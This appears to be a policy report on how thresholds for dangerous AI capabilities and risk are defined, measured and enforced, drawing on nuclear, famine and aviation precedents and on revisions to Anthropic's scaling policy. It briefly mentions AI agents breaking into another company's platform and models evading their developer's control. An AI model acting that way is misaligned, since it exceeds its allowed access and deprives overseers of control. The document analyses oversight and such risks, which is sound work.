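Nuclear regulators, like aviation regulators, limit risk directly. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these. Between the limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.

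Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they concern harm to society, which is the reason for having any threshold. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for biology and cyberattacks may accept far more danger in one area than the other without noticing. It can compare the two if it measures both risks in a common unit, such as expected deaths. A risk threshold also leaves the choice of safeguards open, so the company can adopt better ones when they appear.

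Their main objection to risk thresholds is that someone has to estimate the risk. Suppose 100 people a year try to carry out a biological attack, and a new model raises each one's chance of success by 0.2 percentage points. The expected number of extra attacks is

100 × 0.002 = 0.2 a year,

or one every five years. But intelligence agencies can't count would-be attackers precisely, and laboratory trials give only a rough idea of how much a model helps. If each input could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, there may be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 attackers, and the rise may be anywhere from 0.02 to 2 points. The answer then runs from 0.002 extra attacks a year to 20, which is the difference between one attack in 500 years and one every two or three weeks.

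Both inputs are unlikely to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each factor of ten marks a 95% range, the 95% range for the result is roughly 0.008 to 5 extra attacks a year. That range is still too wide to be much help. If the limit is one extra attack a century, or 0.01 a year, the central estimate is 20 times the limit, but the range includes values below it.

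A company that wants to release its model can also use this uncertainty to lower its risk estimate. If it assumes 30 attackers instead of 100, and a rise of 0.07 points instead of 0.2, the estimate falls from 0.2 to about 0.02. Each assumption is well within the range, so a critic could not easily show that either was dishonest. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single assessor controls the total, and having regulators check the result or make their own estimate. Government involvement would also help because companies know what their models can do, but governments have the intelligence about who might misuse them.

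Even a perfect estimate of risk would leave open how much risk to accept, and other industries have no single standard to copy. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found annual limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a 100,000-fold difference. Part of the difference comes from what each limit covers. American regulators once limited the risk from each of three rocket launch hazards to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a combined one of 100 in a million. The overall standard hardly changed, even though the new number is more than three times as high, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million.

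For AI, a regulator would also have to choose the baseline for measuring added risk. If a company may compare its model with the models it expects rivals to release, the risk it adds will look small. Every company could then justify taking risks by saying that others are about to take them.

### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which companies would then use to make decisions. A company would choose a risk limit, then model how an attack could happen, and finally work out how capable an AI model would have to be to push the risk over the limit.

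In the biological example, suppose the limit is again 0.01 extra attacks a year, with 100 people trying. Suppose also that someone who masters the laboratory work has a one in 100 chance of completing everything else, such as getting the materials and releasing the agent. If a model raises the share who master the laboratory work by *u*, the expected number of extra attacks is 100 × *u* × 0.01, which equals *u*. To stay within the limit, *u* must be no more than 0.01, or one percentage point.

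This is a definite capability threshold, and the company can compare it with what its tests can detect. In Active Site's trial, 6.6% of the novices without AI completed the core laboratory tasks. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6%, and Active Site had 153 in total. So the company would know that it can't test for the threshold directly and has to act on an earlier sign, such as scores on quick tests.

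The threshold is still uncertain, however. If the number of attackers and the one in 100 chance could each be wrong by a factor of ten, the threshold could be anywhere from a hundredth of a percentage point to 100 points, a level no model could exceed. This is why Koessler and colleagues want risk limits to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. The calculation is still worth doing because the company has to write down its assumptions, and someone who thinks the threshold is too lax can then point to the assumption they reject.

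When Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, companies seemed to focus on whether a capability could lead to a catastrophe and to pay little attention to how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, for example if few attackers exist or society has good defences.

### Defining catastrophe by deaths and dollars

Statutes usually fix the severity of the harm and leave its probability vague. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

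A court can use these numbers after an incident to decide whether it was catastrophic, but they are of little use to someone deciding whether to release a model. The model in the worked example might cause 0.2 extra attacks a year, each killing thousands. Each attack would exceed the 50-death limit, but the statute does not specify whether a risk of that size is "material", or what to conclude when the estimate ranges from 0.002 to 20 attacks a year. The words "single incident" also exclude some very large harms. If criminals used a model to steal $30,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate frauds, the total loss would be $3 billion, but no single fraud would come near the limit.

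This matters less than it might in SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk sets which dangers large developers' safety frameworks must cover and does not trigger a halt. Legislators had earlier treated "dangerous capabilities" as a separate concept but merged it into that definition, according to the California State Assembly. The law therefore uses compute to decide which developers it covers, and deaths and damage in dollars to describe what they must prevent. Companies choose the capability thresholds at which they act.

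Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in October 2026, would have given similar numbers a much larger role. The government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The danger also had to be imminent (Tech Times UK, *Anthropic's AI Bill*, 2026). Hashim argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

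The word "imminent" does set a time to act, but that time is probably too late for biological weapons. An attacker might need several years to develop a weapon, so no attack would be imminent when the model was released. By the time one was, the attacker would already have had the model's help, and if anyone could download the model, the government could not withdraw it. Without the word "imminent", officials would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be before a model "threatens" it. If any probability is enough, they could block almost every capable model.

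California may soon face the same problem. In November 2026 a state report recommended giving officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If legislators adopt these recommendations, officials will need a test for when an emergency has begun, and they will have to apply it before anyone can count the deaths or the damage.

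## What makes a threshold trackable?

A threshold is trackable if people can find out that AI has crossed it while they still have time to act, and if they would get the same answer whoever did the measuring. That takes eight things:

- The definition settles borderline cases.
- The indicator follows the thing people care about.
- Independent judges reach the same verdict.
- The instrument still works at the level where the line lies.
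- Results arrive before action is due.
- The company or country under test can't easily shift the result.
- Someone with both access and independence gives the verdict.
- An action follows.

### Definitions, indicators and judges

People usually write a threshold when every model is well below it, so a vague definition does no harm at first. It becomes a problem when a model comes close, because a lot of money may then depend on whether the model has crossed the threshold. It is better to look for borderline cases early. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, found several in the first version of Anthropic's RSP, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". That wording leaves out AI that helps to start a war by setting off an arms race. It also doesn't settle how to treat models that are each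 below the threshold but exceed it when used together.

Drafters could test a threshold by writing 20 imaginary cases near the line and asking several people to classify them separately. Easy cases would make the judges look more reliable than they are. If two judges each call 10% of models dangerous, they will agree on 82% of them even if they choose at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 90% agreement would be only modestly better than chance.

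Judges can also agree perfectly about an indicator that measures the wrong thing. Statisticians call the match between a measure and the concept behind it construct validity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tests it for METR's time horizon, using results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI and compared that with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder for AI, as the measure assumes, but difficulty hardly rose among tasks that take people between about two and 30 minutes.

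A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. A threshold in the flat stretch would have been a poor one, because a small improvement could carry a model past it. For longer tasks the relation is close to a straight line, which is reassuring for thresholds set in hours. It is little guide to thresholds set in months, because the data contain no tasks that long.

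A test also needs enough tasks on both sides of the threshold. Suppose a test has 200 tasks but only eight are as hard as the threshold. One lucky success then raises the score at that level by 12.5 percentage points, however precise the overall average is. METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide for much the same reason.

### How long does a trend take to show?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how fast scores rise, and a rate of change takes longer to measure than a level. The best score on the ECI had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a doubled pace would be 28. Suppose, for illustration, that each model's score has a random error of 3 points. If someone draws the best-fitting line through the scores, the standard error of its slope is

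σ / √Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²,

where σ is the error per model, *t* is each model's release date in years and *t̄* is the average date.

Six models spread evenly over six months are dated 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 years. Their average date is 0.25, and the squared distances from it add up to 0.175. If scores scatter around the trend line by 3 points, the standard error of its slope is 3 / √0.175, or about 7.2 points a year. For twelve models spread evenly over a full year, the squared distances add up to 1.18 and the standard error falls to about 2.8 points a year.

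Most of that gain comes from waiting longer. Doubling the period halves the error, while doubling the number of models within the same period divides it by only about 1.3. To match the one-year precision in six months, a company would need about 55 models, or tests that cut the error per model from 3 points to just over 1.

The last column below shows how much progress a company would make during the wait if its pace really had doubled:

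| Period | Models | Standard error of the slope | 95% range if the measured slope is 28 | Progress meanwhile, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 | 7.2 | 14 to 42 | 1 |
| 8 months | 8 | 4.9 | 18 to 38 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 12 | 2.8 | 23 to 33 | 2 |
| 18 months | 18 | 1.5 | 25 to 31 | 3 |

After six months, even a measured doubling would be barely distinguishable from no change. If a company acted whenever it could not rule out a doubling, it would raise a false alarm about half the time when its pace had stayed at 14. If it acted only when it could show that its pace had risen, it would miss a real doubling about half the time. Both errors become rare after a year, but by then a company whose pace has doubled has already made the two years of progress that the threshold was supposed to warn about.

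It could compromise and act when the six-month slope exceeds 21, halfway between the old pace and the doubled one. Each check would then have about a 16% chance of a false alarm and the same chance of missing a doubling. With a check every six months, the chance of at least one false alarm in two years would be about 50%. That may be acceptable if the action is an extra review, but it is hardly acceptable if the action is a halt to training.

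A single record is even weaker evidence of the pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. With an error of 3 points, about one model in six would score at least 3 points above the trend by chance.

Real measurements are less certain than this because the old pace is also an estimate. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic, based on about a year of newer models, ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old pace, while the twelve-month row above corresponds to 1.6 to 2.4. Epoch AI has at least improved its estimates of the error in each score, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains.

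These scores have no natural unit, and more data would not solve that. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) finds the same problem in every measure of AI capability. A company can at least set the scale, baseline and period in advance, so that nobody can choose them after seeing the scores.

A threshold based on a trend is therefore better at confirming a change than at warning of one. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this delay by letting the company act on its own forecast, but outsiders then have to trust that forecast. The alternative is to let an early, noisy signal trigger the less burdensome precautions and keep the more burdensome ones for when the trend is clear.

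### Famine

Humanitarian agencies have a threshold that is about as clear as one could hope for, and it still depends on access and usually comes late. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC (2024), is an international partnership that grades hunger in five phases. An area is in famine, the highest phase, when it meets three criteria:

- At least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food.
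- At least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished.
- At least two people in every 10,000 die each day from starvation, or from malnutrition combined with disease.

Each criterion makes up for a weakness in the others. A disease outbreak could raise the death rate where food is plentiful, and malnutrition could stay high for years where few people are dying. When all three figures are above their thresholds, few causes other than famine could explain it.

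Collecting the figures is hard because famines often happen during wars. In July 2024, reviewers found famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Sudan, after more than 15 months of violence had severely restricted access. The IPC (2019) expanded its rules for such places when it revised its manual. Analysts can classify an area as in famine "with reasonable evidence" if they have clear evidence for two of the three criteria and reasonably judge from everything else they know that the area has probably met the third. The higher grade, "solid evidence", requires clear evidence for all three.

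AI companies could copy this. Saying that a model has crossed a threshold "with reasonable evidence" would be more informative than saying that the company can't rule it out, which covers everything from a slight suspicion to near certainty. The rule also reduces the advantage of keeping surveyors out, because a missing figure no longer prevents a finding.

Every famine classification requires an outside review. A committee of four to six independent experts conducts it, and the process usually takes two to three weeks, according to *The Famine Review Process and Famine Review Committee (FRC)* (2024), a guide from the famine-warning network FEWS NET. The committee's report then becomes public. In an area of 500,000 people, the mortality criterion means at least 100 deaths a day, so at least 1,400 people would die during a two-week review and at least 2,100 during a three-week review.

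The IPC warns that action after a famine declaration is a late response, because many people have already died by then. It therefore has lower phases, projections and a separate warning for areas at risk of famine if conditions get worse than expected. A classification does not oblige anyone to act. Governments and international agencies make the formal declaration and decide what help to send.

### Nuclear material

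Nuclear inspectors have to detect a theft before anyone can make use of it, so their threshold includes a time limit as well as an amount. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which it can't exclude that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It then estimates how long the material would take to turn into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming that the necessary plants already exist and work:

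| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make weapon parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Inspectors under this system need to visit a store of plutonium metal far more often than one of low-enriched uranium. The interval depends on how long the next step towards a bomb would take, so nobody has to judge whether the country intends to build one.

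AI companies could work out their own deadlines the same way. Suppose a company needs 12 months to confirm that its pace has doubled, and its pace doubles every year. By the time it could confirm the first doubling, it would be moving at four times its old pace, which is already within the range that Anthropic wants its threshold to warn about, so the company would need a faster test or a lower threshold.

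A threshold's value also affects what inspections cost. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, based on different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, so its member states treat any change as a political matter, and a threshold can stay in place because a better one would be too expensive to measure.

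The instrument may also be too coarse. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure the flow to within 1%. The annual uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Balancing the accounts monthly reduces the uncertainty to about 7 kg for each month, but someone who removed 1 kg a month would still have a significant quantity after eight months, and each loss would be too small to notice.

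The agency also plans for cheating. Its glossary lists ways of hiding a theft, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrowing material from another site for an inspection. One inspection doesn't have to catch everything. If each has a 50% chance of spotting dummy fuel, and the chances are independent, there is a 94% chance that at least one of four inspections will spot it.

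Safety frameworks contain far less about how a company might influence its own results. A company could do this without falsifying anything, by picking a slow or fast year as the baseline, training a model on tasks that resemble the test, or leaving an unusually strong internal model out of the trend. An evaluator who chose the models and dates, and kept some of the test tasks secret, could prevent much of this.

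### Looking for earlier signs

Part of the timing problem would disappear if testers could look for skills that must appear before a dangerous ability does. *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, proposes breaking each dangerous ability into the smaller skills it requires. Developers would report these skills to government AI safety institutes as soon as they found them, before releasing the model. Each skill could also trigger its own safeguards, so that protection increased in steps instead of all at once near the red line.

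Precursors are most useful for ruling out a capability. If an attack needs four skills and a model clearly lacks one of them, the model can't carry out the attack alone. If it has all four, it may still be unable to combine them, so testers need to investigate further.

The argument holds only if the skill is necessary. A model might find a route that doesn't need it, or a human partner might supply it. Kasirzadeh's point about combinations also applies, since one model could supply a skill that another lacks. Precursors are probably a more reliable guide to what AI can do alone than to how much it can help people.

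Apollo Research wants developers to agree on a common list of precursors, first through the Frontier Model Forum and later through official standards bodies. Outsiders could then compare companies, and a company would find it harder to drop a precursor just as its model acquired it.

### Combining indicators

Another remedy is to use several indicators, as the famine classification does, but the result depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose a company has three, each of which detects a real crossing 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the possible rules perform like this:

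| Rule for acting | Detects a real crossing | Gives a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 80% | 10% |
| Any of the three | 99% | 27% |
| At least two of the three | 90% | 3% |
| All three | 51% | 0.1% |

Acting when two of the three indicators show a crossing is better in both respects than relying on one. Requiring all three would miss half of the real crossings, but a company reluctant to act could adopt that rule and appear strict.

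Using several indicators helps less if they all have the same errors. Three coding benchmarks will all overstate the abilities of a model that its developer trained mainly on coding problems. A staff survey, a benchmark and a record of spending on experiments are less likely to be wrong in the same way.

Nguyen and Fithian point out that a score combining many benchmarks, such as the ECI, is harder to interpret than a measure in hours of human work.

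Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* keeps three indicators separate: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic published its own figures for all three. Separate figures are useful because a rise in automated research is more worrying if oversight is getting worse. They would be more useful with a rule for what happens when the figures change.

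Jakub Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the proposal, companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. A company would then know what it had to do before going further. But the milestone is itself a threshold, and the ability to understand a model is probably harder to measure than its loss.

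### Who gives the verdict?

Whoever judges whether a threshold has been crossed needs to see the evidence and be free to announce an unwelcome answer. Company staff can see the evidence but work for the party with the most to lose, while most outsiders are free to speak but see only what the company publishes. METR came closest to having both when it assessed Anthropic, though it could not publish most of its key evidence, and Anthropic made the formal decision itself.

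Anthropic now plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three above. Using several organisations should help, because a company can't easily dismiss a finding they all report, and each would know that the others might notice what it left out. The value of the arrangement depends largely on whether the evaluators can publish without the company's consent and whether the company can end the arrangement when it dislikes a report.

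The US government has set dates for something less ambitious. On 3 December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House on a timetable for a voluntary accord they had signed in September, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

| What each company is to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to keep watch on the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
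| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Auditing this is sensible after a year in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's platform. But none of the five commitments requires an auditor to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

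Each company also chooses its own auditor, and must do so at least a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and one hired before the standards exist may help write the rules for the audit. A government could reduce the incentive to be lenient by assigning auditors from an approved list, or by paying them from a fee on all developers. To address the second problem, it would need standards that the companies did not write alone.

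Work on shared standards has started. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes Appia, an effort to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries. In a separate policy document, OpenAI promises to advocate compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. If companies used the same definitions and tests, an auditor could compare them and use a rival's result to judge whether a threshold was unusually strict or lax.

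Kasirzadeh suggests tying what companies owe to how accurate their risk classifications turn out to be. This would give them a financial reason to judge accurately, countering the commercial pressure to rate a dangerous model as safe. But it works only if someone eventually learns whether a classification was right, and for rare catastrophes the answer may take many years or come too late for any payment to matter.

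### How the main thresholds score

The scores below are rough judgements, and a stricter grader would change some of them. "In time" means early enough to take the action the threshold is supposed to trigger. The AGI clause is the version OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to in 2025, which includes an expert panel. The two-month time horizon is a critic's proposal that no company has adopted.

OpenAI's cyber threshold is the most trackable of those for dangerous abilities, mainly because a working attack is direct evidence of the ability. Training compute scores well on almost everything except whether it measures the right thing. The AGI clause lacked a usable definition, although it had an outside judge and serious consequences. The Metaculus question has clear criteria but no consequences.

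| Threshold | Clear definition | Valid indicator | Judges agree | Works at the line | In time | Hard to shift | Outside judge | Action follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI (Karnofsky) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AGI clause (OpenAI and Microsoft) | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
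| AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks (Davidson) | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| AI self-improvement, Critical (OpenAI) | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Two-month time horizon | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Doubled AI progress (Anthropic) | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Significant help to novices with biological weapons | No | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
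| Cyberattacks, Critical (OpenAI) | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Training compute (EU and California) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Limit on estimated risk | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Famine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Significant quantity of nuclear material | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

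## What goes wrong when a strategy depends on something nobody measures?

When nobody measures the threshold a strategy depends on, people usually keep supporting the strategy, but it stops guiding what anyone does. Its supporters expect it to apply at different times, and when AI gets close to the threshold, the company that committed to it decides what it means or drops it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because the company has explained many of its changes to the policy and outsiders have argued about them at length.

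### Supporters who mean different things

A vague trigger helps a plan win support because each supporter can assume the trigger they prefer. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement doesn't specify what level of ability or automation should trigger their use. One signer commented that pacing works "only if it is done internationally", while another wanted to pace "the riskiest capabilities".

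People have since used the phrase for very different plans. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, uses it to mean controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. The project wants to pause AI research as soon as possible. In September, Amodei (2026) called for capabilities to improve more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but two months later he described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". An official who asked the project and Amodei whether to stop AI research now would get opposite answers.

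Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, read the employees' statement as a request to prepare, not to change the pace immediately. That is a good defence of the statement, because the tools may take years to build and people can agree to start without agreeing when to use them. But the choice of tools depends partly on what would trigger their use. A limit on computing power needs inspectors in data centres, while a limit on capability needs good tests. The organisers could have asked each signer to write down separately what they would need to see before using the tools, and published the range of answers.

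### Definitions that come late

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, described the safeguards for its second and third safety levels in detail but left the fourth and later levels mostly undefined. The company hoped to define them as it learned what stronger models could do. The problem is that whoever writes a definition late already knows how hard it will be to meet. When Anthropic restructured the policy in February 2026, it acknowledged that it could have defined the higher levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve". It decided this would undermine the policy's purpose and stopped specifying the levels instead.

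A less candid company could have chosen the easy definition, and outsiders would have struggled to prove that it had. OpenAI, for instance, defined its "research intern" in the same announcement where it declared the goal met.

Late definitions do have an advantage, because people know more when they write them. In 2023 language models were essentially chat programs, so detailed security rules written then for the agents of 2026 would probably have been wrong. A company could keep this advantage and reduce the conflict of interest by publishing its verdict under both the old and the new definition for one round of tests. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in July 2026 and published a risk report in August. If the report had included both verdicts, readers could have seen whether the new wording changed the verdict.

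### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on whether the policy requires proof that a threshold has been crossed or proof that it hasn't. Anthropic's 2025 policy treated a threshold as crossed when there was doubt, which is why Claude Opus 4 got new protections. The evidence on AI-driven acceleration was at least as doubtful in August 2026, but by then the policy required Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling, so doubt was no longer enough to count the threshold as crossed. If the company had applied the 2025 rule to the same evidence, it would have declared the threshold met about three months earlier than it did.

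A simple calculation shows what each burden of proof assumes. Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *C* the cost of acting when it has not, and *M* the cost of failing to act when it has. Acting is worthwhile if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *M*).

If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed exceeds about 5%. If the two errors are equally bad, it should wait for 50%. A company that demands 95% confidence before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed crossing, which few people would defend for a catastrophic risk.

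The formula gives a lower bar for an outside review than for stopping a training run, because *C* is much smaller for the review. The usual objection to a low bar, that a vague worry could halt everything, therefore doesn't apply to the review.

### Figures that trigger nothing

Companies now publish a good deal of data on how much of their research AI has automated. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) welcome such data from Anthropic and OpenAI but point out that neither company has proposed a level at which the figures would trigger limits.

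They also object that none of the figures measures whether the staff understand the work. OpenAI reports how often people intervene, but a researcher who doesn't know how a program works can still intervene when it crashes. In the leading open-source AI projects they studied, the amount of code had grown while reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

Their alternative is to audit people. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the team responsible to explain it without help from AI. Between them, the team members must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how they did the work, and have a good grasp of the main findings. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably. If they fail, they must stop developing that work, and any release that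 depends on it, until they have fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

This gives the company a definite action and makes it harder for staff to approve code they have not read. If staff don't understand 10% of the company's projects, auditors who examine 30 at random have a 96% chance of finding at least one of those projects (1 − 0.9^30). Their estimate of the overall rate would be much less certain, because three failures in 30 audits are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 2% to 27%. The pass mark is also a threshold, and it depends on the auditors' judgement. Even a team that understands all its work could be making dangerously fast progress.

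A company could reasonably say that it publishes figures without cut-offs because nobody yet knows which values are dangerous. Bodkin and colleagues quote a surveyed researcher who thought precision could be a problem: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. This is a fair objection, to some extent, to automatic halts, but a much weaker one to a rule that brings in outside reviewers at a certain figure, because the reviewers could decide whether the figure means anything.

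### Promises that lapse

A company gives up little by promising to stop at a threshold its models are far from reaching. Keeping the promise becomes harder as the models approach the threshold, because by then rivals have similar models and the company has more revenue to lose. If the company can also rewrite the promise, it will be most tempted to do so just before it would have to stop.

Anthropic used to describe its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, set out what else changed:

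| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses development and release | Anthropic explains the risks in a public report and may go ahead |
| Future safeguards | Start high, but Anthropic may lower them if rivals have weaker ones | Start lower, but Anthropic raises them if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |
| Security against state attackers | A commitment for higher levels | A recommendation to the whole industry |
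| AI that can do entry-level research | Anthropic must make a case that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level | No such requirement |
| Existing protections against biological and chemical misuse | In force | Still in force, with a promise to maintain them |

Anthropic reasoned in part that its tests were ambiguous and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. It added that politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth than in safety. It also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

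A pause by one company can't delay the first dangerous model by more than that company's lead over its nearest rival, unless the pause changes what others do. If a company that is three months ahead pauses for a year, its rival will build a dangerous model three months after the company would have. The world gains three months, and the company ends up nine months behind.

Williams and Freund think a pause might have changed that. It would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted governments or rivals to act. A report that finds the risk unacceptably high and then defends releasing the model would probably get much less attention.

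They also give a reason for the change related to measurement. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Removing those obligations should make its verdicts more honest, but it also makes them a weaker safeguard, because they have fewer consequences.

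People disagree about how firm the old promise was. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version contained a broader exception. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and would then press the US government to regulate. With several companies a few months apart, those conditions would have been fairly easy to meet.

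Many people nevertheless believed that Anthropic had bound itself. One critic on LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. Others objected that people had made career decisions because of it. They had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards over time, but not to remove the if-then promise that was the policy's purpose. Some thought the financial interests of Anthropic's leaders deserved more attention. The most basic objection was that if a company can change its promise whenever it stops believing in a pause, it has promised only to pause when it wants to.

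Defenders replied that the policy had clearly stated its conditions, and that anyone should expect a completely new kind of policy to change a lot. They also said that voluntary promises were always supposed to lead to regulation, which now looked unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had suggested escape clauses for just this situation in his Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments.

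These replies are convincing about the policy's text but less so about its effect, since most of the policy's value came from people believing Anthropic would act on it. If the promise depended on governments following, Anthropic should have made this far clearer to the people relying on it. Williams and Freund, who broadly accept the company's reasons for the change, also think it failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding.

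Their verdict became more favourable as they studied the new policy. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. The exception would have given the company a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was untrue. They therefore preferred the last option, though they worried that some of the 11 other companies with similar frameworks would use it as an excuse to weaken their own.

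Anthropic's fourth option was to promise less. It could have promised to delay training for up to three months if it reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready. A promise with a fixed maximum delay is easier to keep than one that might stop the company indefinitely. Version 3.0 has a similar provision about a "clear lead", but somebody has to measure the lead too. Anthropic would have to decide how many months ahead it was, which tests to use, and whether to count rivals' unreleased models.

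The dispute returned in November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, led by the Center for AI Safety, accuses the company of racing to build AI that it considers dangerous and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". More than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). The Center also cited the February decision on pausing (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

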